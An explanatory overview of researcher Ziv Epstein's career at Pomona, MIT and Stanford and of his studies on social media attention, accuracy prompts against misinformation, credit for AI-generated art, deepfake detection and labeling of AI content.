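# Ziv Epstein: career and research from the MIT Media Lab to Stanford and back to MIT

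## Who is Ziv Epstein, and where has Epstein worked?

Ziv Epstein is an American computer scientist, designer and multimedia artist who studies how social media platforms and generative AI affect what people see, believe and make. He earned his master's degree and doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University from 2023 to 2025, and then returned to MIT, where he was a postdoctoral associate as of August 2026. (A postdoctoral post is a fixed-term research job that scientists usually hold between the doctorate and a permanent position.) This outline comes from *Ziv Epstein*, a speaker biography that Yale's Institute for Foundations of Data Science (FDS) published for a 2026 conference. Most of the detail comes from other sources, and the sources do not always agree.

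### The field and its terms

According to MIT Media Lab's *Ziv Epstein*, a profile from his doctoral years, his work combines design with computational social science, the study of human behaviour with large digital datasets, online experiments and computer models. The acknowledgments in his master's thesis, *Perceptions of Agency*, give some idea of the scale. Epstein (2019) thanked 3,927 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, who had taken part in nine studies, and 5,634 people whose uploaded pictures were used to train an image-generating system.

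Much of Epstein's research concerns the attention economy, a market in which platforms earn money by capturing people's attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. A platform therefore gains when users stay longer and react more. Its main tool for this is engagement-based ranking, which orders a social media feed by how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or dwell on each post. The platform records what a user did with earlier posts, uses that record to estimate how they will react to each new one, gives some reactions more weight than others, and puts the highest-scoring posts on top. It then uses the user's reactions to those posts in the next round of estimates.

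The ranking system on X (formerly Twitter) counts reading time and reposts and gives particular weight to replies, according to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. A reply raises the score whether it was written in agreement or anger. Epstein's most recent studies of feeds start from that ambiguity.

His other main subject is generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video from a prompt or from examples. He came to it through images, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. His 2019 thesis deals in part with who deserves credit for a portrait that such a system generated.

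### Pomona College

On the title page of that thesis, Epstein lists his first degree as a B.A. from Pomona College, a liberal arts college in Claremont, California, in 2017. A short geometry paper, *Visualizing Scissors Congruence* (Devadoss, Epstein and Smirnov, 2016), supports this, since Epstein and Dmitriy Smirnov signed it from Pomona's computer science department. Their coauthor, Satyan Devadoss, was a mathematician at Williams College. The paper presents an interactive web program. Smirnov and Epstein explain on the program's page, *Scissors Congruence*, that the idea came from a geometry course Devadoss taught at Harvey Mudd College.

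The program demonstrates a theorem from the early nineteenth century that if two polygons have the same area, one can be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged into the other. The proof gives explicit steps, so a computer can animate it. The program divides the starting polygon into triangles, then cuts and reassembles each triangle into a rectangle. It recuts the rectangles to the same width and stacks them into a single tall rectangle. Because the target polygon has the same area, the same process turns it into an identical rectangle, and reversing that process turns the rectangle into the target. If a user draws two polygons of different sizes, the program rescales them first.

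After Epstein reached MIT, the project was one of the Experts' Choice winners in the 2018 Vizzies, a scientific visualisation competition, according to MIT Media Lab's *Visualizing Scissors Congruence wins a Vizzy*. Although it has little to do with misinformation or feeds, it shows an early taste for building working tools that let other people try out an idea. Several of the later projects are also tools of this kind.

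### The MIT Media Lab, 2017–2023

The Media Lab is a research laboratory in MIT's School of Architecture and Planning, and its students take degrees in a programme called Media Arts and Sciences. Epstein submitted his master's thesis there in May 2019 and received the degree that June. He thanked his supervisor, Iyad Rahwan, for two years of freedom to explore, which suggests Epstein arrived in about 2017, straight after Pomona. The other two examiners were Andrew Lippman, then associate director of the Media Lab, and Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University. An anthropologist was an unusual examiner for someone with a computer science background, and Epstein credited Seaver with opening up cultural anthropology to him.

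MIT Media Lab lists Epstein among the former research assistants of Scalable Cooperation, a group that Rahwan led. The group studied how people organise themselves to cooperate in large numbers, and how social media and AI change that. It no longer exists. MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation* is now an archive page, and Rahwan has left MIT. That probably explains why Epstein finished his doctorate in a different group, Human Dynamics, under Alex "Sandy" Pentland, though neither group's page gives a reason for the move.

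Epstein received his doctorate in 2023. His dissertation, *The dynamics of attention in digital ecosystems*, is about how attention works on social media and how better platform design could limit misinformation. The MIT library dates the dissertation to June 2023, and Yale's biography gives the same year for the degree. The MIT Media Lab's list of his publications mistakenly dates it to 2019, perhaps through confusion with his master's thesis.

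Sources differ on who supervised the dissertation. The library's record lists Pentland as the only adviser, but Epstein writes on his home page that Pentland and David Rand advised him jointly. Rand, who studies how people make decisions, held a chair in management science and in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. The announcement of the defence, MIT Media Lab's *Ziv Epstein Dissertation Defense*, partly reconciles the two accounts, since it lists both men on the committee, along with the computer scientist Elena Glassman. Pentland, unlike Rand, held his chair in Media Arts and Sciences, the programme that awarded the degree. The library therefore probably recorded the formal adviser within the programme, while Epstein named the two people who actually guided the work.

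The publication record fits that reading. Epstein already thanked Rand as a collaborator in the master's thesis, and the two published together in 2019, 2021 and 2023, each time with the psychologist Gordon Pennycook. The 2021 article appeared in *Nature*. Epstein also often worked with Matt Groh, a fellow Media Lab student who finished in 2023 as well, on art made with AI and on deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos.

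Between the doctorate and Stanford, Epstein worked briefly as a postdoc at the MIT Media Lab, a job the later biographies leave out. On 15 June 2023, the MIT News article *If art is how we express our humanity* described Epstein as a Media Lab postdoc who had received his doctorate that year. A 14-author commentary on generative AI in *Science*, with Epstein as lead author, prompted the article. Since the Stanford fellowship also began in 2023, this first postdoc can have lasted only some months.

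### Stanford, 2023–2025

At Stanford, Epstein was a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which brings together researchers from computer science and other fields who work on AI and its effects on people. On his home page, Epstein says he worked there with Michael Bernstein, a professor of computer science and senior fellow of the institute, and Johan Ugander, a specialist in social networks. Stanford's 2026 article confirms that Epstein was a postdoc in Bernstein's laboratory when he did the research it reports. Epstein is the only source for his work with Ugander, but there is no particular reason to doubt him.

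Epstein's research also changed subject with the move. The doctoral work dealt with attention and misinformation, covering both how users come to see a post and what they do with it afterwards. Epstein describes the aim of the postdoctoral work as embedding "individual and societal values" into the algorithms that decide which posts people see.

He was also affiliated with metaLAB, a Harvard group that works across technology, design and the humanities. metaLAB's *Ziv Epstein* lists him as an alumnus, without dates or a role. It describes him as a Stanford fellow, so the text dates from 2023 or later, and the affiliation may have overlapped with the fellowship. It looks like a side affiliation, and neither Yale's biography nor Epstein's home page mentions it.

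### The return to MIT

Epstein has returned to MIT, but three profiles still place him at Stanford. Stanford HAI's staff profile, *Ziv Epstein*, lists him as a current postdoctoral fellow. The other two are *Ziv Green Epstein*, an artist's profile from Ars Electronica, the Austrian organisation for art and technology, and metaLAB's page about him. None of the three is dated, and metaLAB warns that it no longer updates its alumni pages.

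The dated evidence all points to MIT. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), first posted in September 2025, lists Epstein at MIT and his coauthor Bernstein at Stanford. Authors can revise their affiliations after the first posting, so a firmer date is 25 November 2025. That day The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, which had interviewed Epstein, described him as a postdoctoral associate at MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing in *When algorithms create, who's the artist?* (2025). Yale's 2026 biography gives an end date for the fellowship.

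Stanford HAI wrote in an article of 18 August 2026 that Epstein "was a postdoc" in Bernstein's laboratory and is now at MIT. This contradicts the institute's own undated profile of him, which is almost certainly out of date. Epstein's home page may be why the old job keeps spreading. It opens with his MIT post, but the short biography it offers for others to use still places him at Stanford. Several sentences in the institute's profile and in metaLAB's match that biography word for word.

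Epstein's current post is in both the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and the History, Theory and Criticism section of MIT's Department of Architecture. At the college, Epstein belongs to a programme called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC). MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Postdoctoral Fellows Programs* describes SERC's postdocs as a group doing interdisciplinary research on how computing is changing society.

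Epstein's post covers both algorithms and art, and he names an adviser from each side. They are Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Caroline Jones, a professor in the architecture section. According to MIT ACT's *Caroline A. Jones*, she studies modern and contemporary art, particularly the technologies that artists use to make and distribute it. Yale FDS lists Epstein's current topics as auditing the values that ranking algorithms amplify, steering those algorithms towards human values, and the effect of AI on creative work. His research on creative work extends to what the biography calls "interpretative labor", such as divination.

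It is unclear how long Epstein will stay at MIT. The latest dated evidence that he works there is Stanford's article of 18 August 2026, and there is no sign of a new appointment beginning that autumn. But Epstein wrote on his home page that he was looking for an academic job in the 2025–2026 hiring season, and posts of this kind are short. A philosophy fellowship that MIT shares with SERC, advertised on PhilJobs with a July 2026 start, was for one year with the chance of a second. If Epstein's contract is similar, it would end in 2026 or 2027.

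### The art practice

Epstein also exhibits as an artist. Yale FDS lists three places that have featured Epstein's work: Ars Electronica, which runs a well-known festival in Linz; the MIT Museum; and Burning Man, an annual gathering in the Nevada desert where participants build large artworks. Epstein's home page adds the online exhibition space New Art City, a museum of technology in Vienna and the Polish museum Muzeum Sztuki. There Epstein describes the theme of the art as "critical worldbuilding and human agency" in a time of artificial intelligence.

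These biographies don't include titles or years for the works, and their wording is so similar that they probably all derive from a text Epstein supplied. They are good evidence that he shows art in public, but we can infer little from them about how much. Ars Electronica is the best-documented venue because it keeps its own profile of him.

Epstein has also done research at Burning Man. While he was at the MIT Media Lab, the lab reported on a project of his that aimed to map "the networks of cooperation and serendipity" there.

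## What did the doctoral research find about attention and misinformation?

In his dissertation, *The dynamics of attention in digital ecosystems*, Epstein divides attention on social media into two stages, "Try" and "Buy". In the Try stage, a user scrolling through a feed looks at a post, perhaps only for a moment. In the Buy stage, the user decides whether to like or share it. Most earlier research had studied only the Buy stage, because ordinary surveys are bad at recording what people notice.

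The dissertation's work on the Buy stage concerns the accuracy prompt, a short message that makes people think about whether content is true before they decide to share it. Its work on the Try stage includes a field experiment on how other people's choices affect what a user sees. The experiment used "GANimals", hybrid animals generated by an AI system, and more than 10,000 people played with them online (Epstein and Lin, 2022, *Yourfeed*). The main finding is the title of the resulting paper, *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. Of these two lines of work, other researchers have argued over the accuracy prompts.

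### Measuring what people look at

Epstein and Hause Lin, then at MIT and the University of Regina, built Yourfeed, a website that imitates a social media feed, to measure both stages at once. Researchers upload posts and can add their own ranking algorithm. The site randomly assigns each visitor to one version of the feed and records likes, shares and how long each post stays on screen (dwell time).

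People seem to share much less when they see posts in a feed. In a June 2022 pilot with 876 paid participants, people shared 7.7% of posts. In an earlier survey that showed posts one at a time, participants said they would share 32.5%. The two studies were separate, so the comparison is rough, but Epstein and Lin took the gap as a sign that surveys overstate how much people share. Most of the evidence on accuracy prompts comes from surveys. Yourfeed has its own weakness, because pressing "share" doesn't send the post to anyone.

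Epstein and Lin then contributed equally to a study of what holds people's attention, *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement in a social media browsing environment* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 628 Americans completed a session with a feed of 120 posts. Another 872 people rated the posts on qualities such as truth, surprise and provocativeness, and the team combined these ratings into one score for credibility and another for sensationalism. The team also estimated how long each participant took to press the buttons and subtracted that from the dwell time.

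People looked longer at sensational posts but were more likely to like or share credible ones. When a post was one standard deviation more sensational, people looked at it about 4% longer, but the odds that they would engage with it were about 20% lower. The difference in viewing time is small, but feeds that rank posts by viewing time could still favour sensational content that users would not choose to share. Ranking by engagement doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who lingered on a sensational post were then more likely to engage with it.

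### Why people might share what they could recognise as false

Epstein, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook have argued that people often share false news because they don't stop to think about whether it is true. This could explain why people share it even if they prefer to share credible posts. Alternatively, they may believe it, or share it knowingly for partisan gain or attention. In an earlier paper, from 2019, the three researchers asked whether platforms could use ordinary people's judgements to rank distrusted news sources lower in the feed.

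*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) argues that people may share a false story because they don't think about whether it is accurate, even if they can tell true from false and would rather not spread falsehoods. A feed mixes news with family photos and cat videos, and it shows how many people liked each post. People scroll through it quickly, often to relax.

They express this as a model of the benefit, U, that a person expects from sharing a post x:

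U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F(x) is how false or misleading the post is. The C terms are its other qualities, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about one of these qualities, and each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 if not. Only a limited number of the a's can be 1 at once. The higher U(x) is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

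If a person doesn't think about accuracy, a₁ is 0 and the first term disappears, however much they dislike spreading falsehoods. An accuracy prompt should make a₁ more likely to be 1 without changing what the person cares about. If people mostly share false news on purpose, a prompt should do very little, so experimenters can use prompts to test the two explanations against each other.

### The 2021 experiments

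These tests usually measure sharing discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines people share minus the percentage of false ones they share. Suppose people share 40% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so their discernment is 10 percentage points. If a prompt cuts false sharing to 25% and doesn't change true sharing, discernment rises to 15 points. That is a 50% rise in discernment but only a five-point fall in false sharing, so it helps to check which figure a researcher is quoting.

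The best-known tests appeared in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, March 2021). Pennycook is the first of its six authors, Epstein the second and Rand the last. MIT Sloan's *What can be done to reduce the spread of fake news?* (2021) describes Pennycook, Epstein and Mohsen Mosleh as co-lead authors.

The first experiment compared what people believe with what they share. According to MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?*, the team showed 1,015 people 36 political news stories, half true and half false. Participants would consider sharing 37.4% of the false stories that suited their politics, though they rated only 18.2% of those stories as accurate. Most also said it was very important to share only accurate news.

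In the next experiment, half of the 1,507 participants first received an accuracy prompt, which asked them to rate the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline. Everyone then said which political headlines they would share. Without the prompt, people were willing to share 33% of true headlines and 28% of false ones, compared with 34% and 22% with it. Discernment, the gap between the two percentages, rose from 5 points to 12, almost entirely because people were less willing to share false headlines. Two more experiments, with other headlines and a more representative sample, gave similar results. The focus on accuracy also seems to matter, since Pennycook and Rand report that asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were had no effect on discernment.

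A follow-up with 710 people tried to estimate how much false sharing comes from inattention. When participants had to judge each story's accuracy before deciding whether to share it, the proportion of false stories they were willing to share fell from about 30% to 15%. The team attributed that half of false sharing to inattention, about a third to people believing the stories, and the remaining 16% to people knowingly sharing false ones. This breakdown is probably less reliable than the basic effect. Someone who has just marked a story as false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, which would make inattention look more important than it is.

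The team also ran a field experiment on Twitter. The researchers used automated accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" to follow people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that publish misleading content. The 5,379 people who followed back became the subjects. Each received a private message asking whether a nonpolitical headline was accurate. The researchers chose the date of each message at random so they could compare people who had already received it with people who had not yet.

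Few people replied, but they only needed to read the message. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from sites that professional fact-checkers rated as more trustworthy. This is stronger evidence than a survey can give, because it concerns real posts by people who didn't know they were in a study. However, the experiment was too small to detect effects lasting beyond a day, and the researchers scored the outlet rather than the individual story.

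Epstein saw a political advantage in the method. He told MIT Sloan that prompts rely on users' own judgement, so platforms don't have to become "the arbiters of truth". He was also first author of *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (2021), which compared several kinds of prompt in survey experiments with 9,070 Americans. Short digital literacy tips improved discernment, as did asking people how important it is to share only accurate news, but telling people that others value accuracy did little by itself.

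### The 2023 experiment

If thinking about accuracy improves sharing, thinking about sharing might harm people's judgement of accuracy. *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2023) tested this idea. Epstein was first author, and Pennycook and Rand were again co-authors.

The team surveyed 3,157 Americans who used Twitter or Facebook in two waves, showing them true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants judged only whether the headlines were accurate, some said only whether they would share them, and the rest answered both questions in one order or the other. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people who answered the sharing question first were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who judged accuracy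 alone. Those who answered the accuracy question first were 18% worse, possibly because thoughts about sharing one headline carried over to the next.

Wanting to look consistent could also produce this result, since someone who has agreed to share a headline might then call it true to justify the choice. In *Social media* (2023), a commentary in the same journal, the psychologist Valerie Reyna considered both explanations and concluded that the data favour distraction, which makes accuracy judgements noisier in general. When asked about sharing, people rated true headlines as less accurate and false ones as more accurate than they otherwise would. Reyna also pointed out that the underlying ability was intact, because people judged the same headlines better when nobody asked them about sharing. The experiment doesn't address why people come to believe false claims.

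The sharing question affected Republicans more than Democrats for COVID-19 headlines, but not for political headlines. Rand told MIT News that the team had no real explanation for this difference.

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, a study of Americans during election campaigns and the pandemic, reports no direct relation between time spent on popular platforms and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is compatible with the findings of Epstein and his coauthors, because the interference they measured lasts for the moment of decision and need not make people permanently worse at recognising falsehoods.

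### The replication dispute

The main challenge to accuracy prompts came from a Cambridge group and concerned a related paper that Epstein did not write. Pennycook, Rand and three others had reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) that rating one headline nearly tripled people's discernment about COVID-19 news. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated that experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), as part of a large replication programme.

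Their first round, with 701 people, found no effect. The programme's rules then called for more data, and with 1,583 people in total the team found a small effect. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original. However, the team had not corrected for testing the data twice, which raises the risk of a false positive, and a second statistical method gave only weak support for an effect.

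Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that the prompt had worked differently in the two studies. In the original, it made people more willing to share true headlines, although Pennycook's team had predicted that they would share fewer false ones. People did share fewer false headlines in the replication. Roozenbeek's team offered several reasons for the weaker effect, including that the public had become more alert to COVID-19 misinformation by then. The prompt again had the most effect on the headlines that people found least believable, as the inattention account predicts.

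In reply, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 experiments with accuracy prompts that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. The experiments had 26,863 participants, and 11 of the 20 were unpublished. Including every experiment guards against the bias that arises because failed studies often go unpublished. On average, the prompts raised discernment by 72% and reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. They had no significant effect on willingness to share true headlines.

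Both percentages describe the same modest change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between true and false headlines was about 0.05 without a prompt, and the prompt added about 0.04. That increase is a large percentage because the starting gap was small. The pooled analysis is good evidence that the effect exists in surveys, but it isn't an independent check, because one research group ran all the experiments, all with American participants.

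The two groups also disagree about who responds to the prompt. Roozenbeek and colleagues found no significant effect among participants who had passed all three attention checks. In the pooled data, attentive participants responded much more strongly, and the third of participants who failed most of the checks showed no significant effect. The pooled data deserve more weight because the sample is larger, but Pennycook and Rand warn that they measured attention after the prompt, which can distort such comparisons.

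Tests by other researchers mostly suggest that accuracy reminders have a real but small effect. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a reminder modestly improved discernment among people who say they share political news. The American Psychological Association was more reserved, calling the replication record "somewhat mixed" in its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, and noting that nudges seem to weaken as people see more of them.

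### Do prompts work for Republicans?

Party differences matter in practice because, in the more representative of the pooled samples, Republicans had lower sharing discernment to begin with. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect for Democrats but not for Republicans, though the difference between the two groups was not itself significant. Pennycook and Rand found weaker effects for Republicans among Mechanical Turk workers, whom they consider a poor guide to partisan differences, but no party difference in their more representative samples.

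The two sides eventually analysed the question together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and ran the analysis in 70 ways, varying choices such as how to define a Republican. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. The effect differed significantly by party in half of them. The simplest prompt, rating a single headline, had a stronger effect among Democrats.

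This is the best evidence on the question, and it partly supports both sides. Prompts seem to work for American conservatives on average, but the simplest kind probably works less well for them. The evidence doesn't settle the question for every group. The psychological association's statement cites a study in which prompts had no effect on a sample of US conservatives and Spanish far-right voters.

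### Prompts on real platforms

A later study, *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news*, tested prompts in a more realistic setting that mixed news with social posts. The prompt improved the quality of the news people shared but didn't change what they liked. That limits what prompts can achieve on a platform that also uses likes to decide what others see.

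*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest test, which used advertisements to deliver accuracy reminders in randomised trials covering about 33 million people on Facebook and 75,763 on Twitter. Pennycook and Rand were co-authors, but Epstein was not. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the chance of sharing any fell by 2.6% in the hour after they received an ad. This change is tiny for a single user. Its value to a platform depends on how much it costs to show the ads to millions of people and whether they still work after users have seen them many times.

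## What has Epstein's work on generative AI shown?

While studying misinformation, Epstein also ran experiments on how people judge AI-made images. In some of these experiments, he and his former supervisor Iyad Rahwan studied a question from his master's thesis, *Perceptions of Agency*, about who deserves credit for an AI-generated portrait.

### Who gets credit for AI-generated art?

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), for $432,500. It had estimated the price at $10,000. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Christie's promoted the portrait as "not the product of a human mind".

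*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) points out that many people contributed to an AI-generated image sold by the Paris art collective Obvious. Obvious chose the image, printed it and kept all the money from the sale. But it had apparently adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, and the network was trained on Renaissance paintings. Epstein's team, which included Rahwan and David Rand, wanted to know how the public would divide the credit, and whether describing the AI as if it were a person would change the answer.

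Participants read a story about an AI artwork and the four human roles behind it. The artist trains the system, the technologist creates the learning algorithm, the curator picks the final image and takes it to auction, and the "crowd" made the pictures used for training. The work sells at a prestigious auction house in some versions and draws a fine for breaking copyright law in others, so the study covered both credit and blame.

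The first experiment measured how human-like each participant thought the AI was. People who scored above the median gave the AI more responsibility, an average of 4.75 against 3.03 on the study's scale. They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, but no more to the artist, so the artist's relative share shrank. This was only a correlation, so the second experiment varied how the AI was described. One group read about a human artist using the AI as a tool, and the other about an AI artist that acted for itself.

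When the story described the AI as an agent, participants assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the technologist and the AI. They also gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one when dividing $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans. The shares of the curator and the crowd didn't clearly change. Overall, participants held the artist most accountable, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

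Other writers had worried that human-like descriptions of AI would make everyone involved seem less responsible. In this experiment, the description moved responsibility from one person to another. An artist who presents a work as the machine's own creation may therefore lose some of the credit, and some of the blame if things go wrong. The experiment can't show which part of the description mattered, because the "agent" version changed both what the AI did and the words used for it. All the participants came from Mechanical Turk, and their answers are evidence of public opinion but don't establish who deserves the money.

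*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports a later experiment in which 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged users of language models. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a good result if the model had been further trained on that user's own earlier work. The extra training made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user for a harmful result, with a partial exception in China.

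### Can people detect manipulated media?

Epstein, Rahwan and Matt Groh also worked on Deep Angel, a website whose AI system removes objects from photographs. One neural network finds and outlines the object, and another fills the hole with a plausible background. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019), Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested the site's visitors. Each visitor saw two photographs, guessed which one the system had altered, and then learned the answer.

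Between August 2018 and May 2019, the team collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses. Visitors were right 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. Among those who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth, then levelled off. They took 74 seconds on average to complete the ten pairs. The site picked the images at random, so the improvement was not due to later pairs being easier.

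Groh and colleagues suggested that if exposure prepares people for fakes, AI developers who withhold their image generators could leave the public unprepared. The experiment only weakly supports this, because visitors knew that one of the two pictures was altered and got feedback after every guess, neither of which happens on social media. They also practised on a single object-removal system, and the team acknowledged that the findings might not apply to other systems.

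Groh and Epstein then studied deepfake videos with the psychologist Chaz Firestone and the computer scientist Rosalind Picard in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). People and detection software were about equally accurate, according to *Is this real?*, a later study that makes the same comparison. It cautions that viewers may have recognised the politicians in some of the videos. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), people and software also made different mistakes, and crowds that had the software's help could do better.

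These results all concern older generators, and recent ones are much more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes, and one in which they mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on real photographs and images from the generator Midjourney. Participants were right 54% of the time and, unlike visitors to Deep Angel, improved little with repeated attempts.

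Other recent figures are much higher. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people classified about 85% of portraits correctly. They did worse on images from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%) than on ones from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9%). These results probably come from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which tested people between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits from generators available in July 2025.

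The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 85%, since Pavão selected difficult ones. The 86% and 85% figures come from different tasks, picking the altered photograph out of a pair and judging a portrait, so their similarity is not evidence that people have kept pace with the technology since 2019. The newest AI models do better than young adults on the portraits, so software may help viewers more than it did in 2022.

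### Breeding animals with AI

In 2020 Epstein and Groh let the public make their own AI images on Meet the Ganimals, a website for breeding hybrid animals. *Interpolating GANs to Scaffold Autotelic Creativity* (Epstein, Boulais and colleagues, 2020) describes the site, which used BigGAN, a Google image generator. BigGAN represents each category of object as a point in a mathematical space, and a point between "poodle" and "pufferfish" gives an animal with features of both.

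The team kept BigGAN's 396 animal categories, which can be paired to make 78,210 hybrids. Visitors could breed any two of those hybrids, giving more than three billion combinations. To help people find good ones, the site drew 30% of its suggestions from recipes the designers liked and 60% from two kinds of random draw, one of which limited the number of dogs because they account for 118 of the categories. The remaining 10% came from animals that other visitors had rated highly.

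In one month, 4,392 users bred 10,587 animals, and the site generated another 51,110 for people to look at. Visitors could name and rate their discoveries. They rated part-dog animals as significantly cuter than the rest and part-insect animals as less cute.

The site was also built for experiments. It randomly assigned each visitor to one of several separate "worlds", each starting with 100 animals. Visitors "fed" the animals they liked, and unfed ones disappeared from view. Since visitors couldn't see the other worlds, the team could compare how tastes developed in each and test the effect of different page designs. This setup was the basis of the field experiment on social influence in Epstein's dissertation.

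### The argument of the *Science* article

By 2023 anyone could produce polished images from a written prompt, and the public was asking the questions that these small projects had raised. Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) set out an agenda for studying those questions in *Art and the science of generative AI*, a short *Science* article with a longer version online. Aaron Hertzmann, of Adobe Research, had earlier argued that computers are artists' tools and cannot be credited as authors. Epstein and his 13 co-authors take a similar view, calling generative AI a new medium for human artists.

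Epstein and his coauthors mainly compare generative AI with photography. Some nineteenth-century painters thought photography would end their art, but it freed painting from realism and helped give rise to Impressionism. It also put many portrait painters out of work. The researchers admit that the comparison is imperfect, because generative AI learns from other people's art.

The article gives reasons why generative AI could either increase or reduce aesthetic variety. More people can make images, but models tend to reproduce what is common in their training data, and their output may become training data for later models. Creators who want to be seen also have an incentive to make whatever they think a feed's ranking algorithm will promote. But the article also mentions early experiments in which selecting AI-made content by engagement sometimes made it more diverse.

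The ownership questions concern both what goes into a model and what comes out. For training data, the authors describe four approaches:

- treating training as no infringement at all, because the model doesn't directly copy the works
- allowing it as fair use
- requiring a licence from each artist, or at least a way to opt out
- letting developers use any work but making them pay the artist

The output could belong to the user, the developer or, if it closely follows an existing work, the original artist. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* reports that a US appeals court has since upheld, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose owner had listed an AI system as the sole author. That was an extreme case, and the ruling leaves open the article's harder question of how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

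The article argues that researchers need to look at each step of creative work because the usual economic theory is too coarse. Economists had generally expected automation to threaten routine jobs and make creative workers more productive. Cheaper production could increase demand for creative work, or let fewer people produce the same amount. More people might work as artists while average pay falls. Epstein also told MIT News that something may be lost when people no longer start from a blank page.

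The section on media warns of fraud and disinformation, and of people dismissing genuine recordings as fake. It considers two technical defences. Cameras and editing programs can attach a cryptographic record of where a file came from, but this only works if most of the industry adopts it. Forensic software can look for traces of manipulation, but forgers can often evade it.

The article is more useful for its questions than for its predictions, since on most points it leaves the outcome open. Two authors disclosed that they worked for Adobe, which makes generative AI tools, and Epstein and Groh disclosed that they had tested the image generator DALL-E 2 as consultants for OpenAI.

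### What should a label tell people?

Labels are a simpler response to AI-made media, and Epstein's work on them starts by distinguishing two purposes they can serve. Process-based labels describe how content was made, for example "AI-generated", while impact-based labels warn of its possible effects, for example that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2023), a policy paper Epstein wrote with Rand and the political scientists Chloe Wittenberg and Adam Berinsky, argues that platforms and lawmakers should decide which purpose a label is meant to serve before they design it.

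Suppose one person posts a fantasy landscape made with an image generator and presents it as art. Another posts a real photograph of an old flood, with a caption claiming that it happened yesterday. The two kinds of label treat these posts in opposite ways:

| Post | Process-based label | Impact-based label |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made landscape, presented as art | "AI-generated" | None |
| Real flood photograph with a false caption | None | "Misleading" |

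A platform that uses only process-based labels would label the harmless picture and leave the deceptive one unlabeled. Impact-based labels would cover the deceptive photograph, but someone has to establish that the caption is false, and many people distrust fact-checkers. Wittenberg and colleagues say that process-based labels may seem more neutral, and that it may be easier to establish how a picture was made than whether a claim is true. A platform could use both kinds. The policy paper suggests that a process-based label should probably not affect a post's place in the feed, but that platforms should perhaps show misleading AI-made posts to fewer people.

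Meta encountered the problem with process-based labels in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs after small edits, such as extending a background. Users complained that the label felt like a punishment. Meta then revised it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*.

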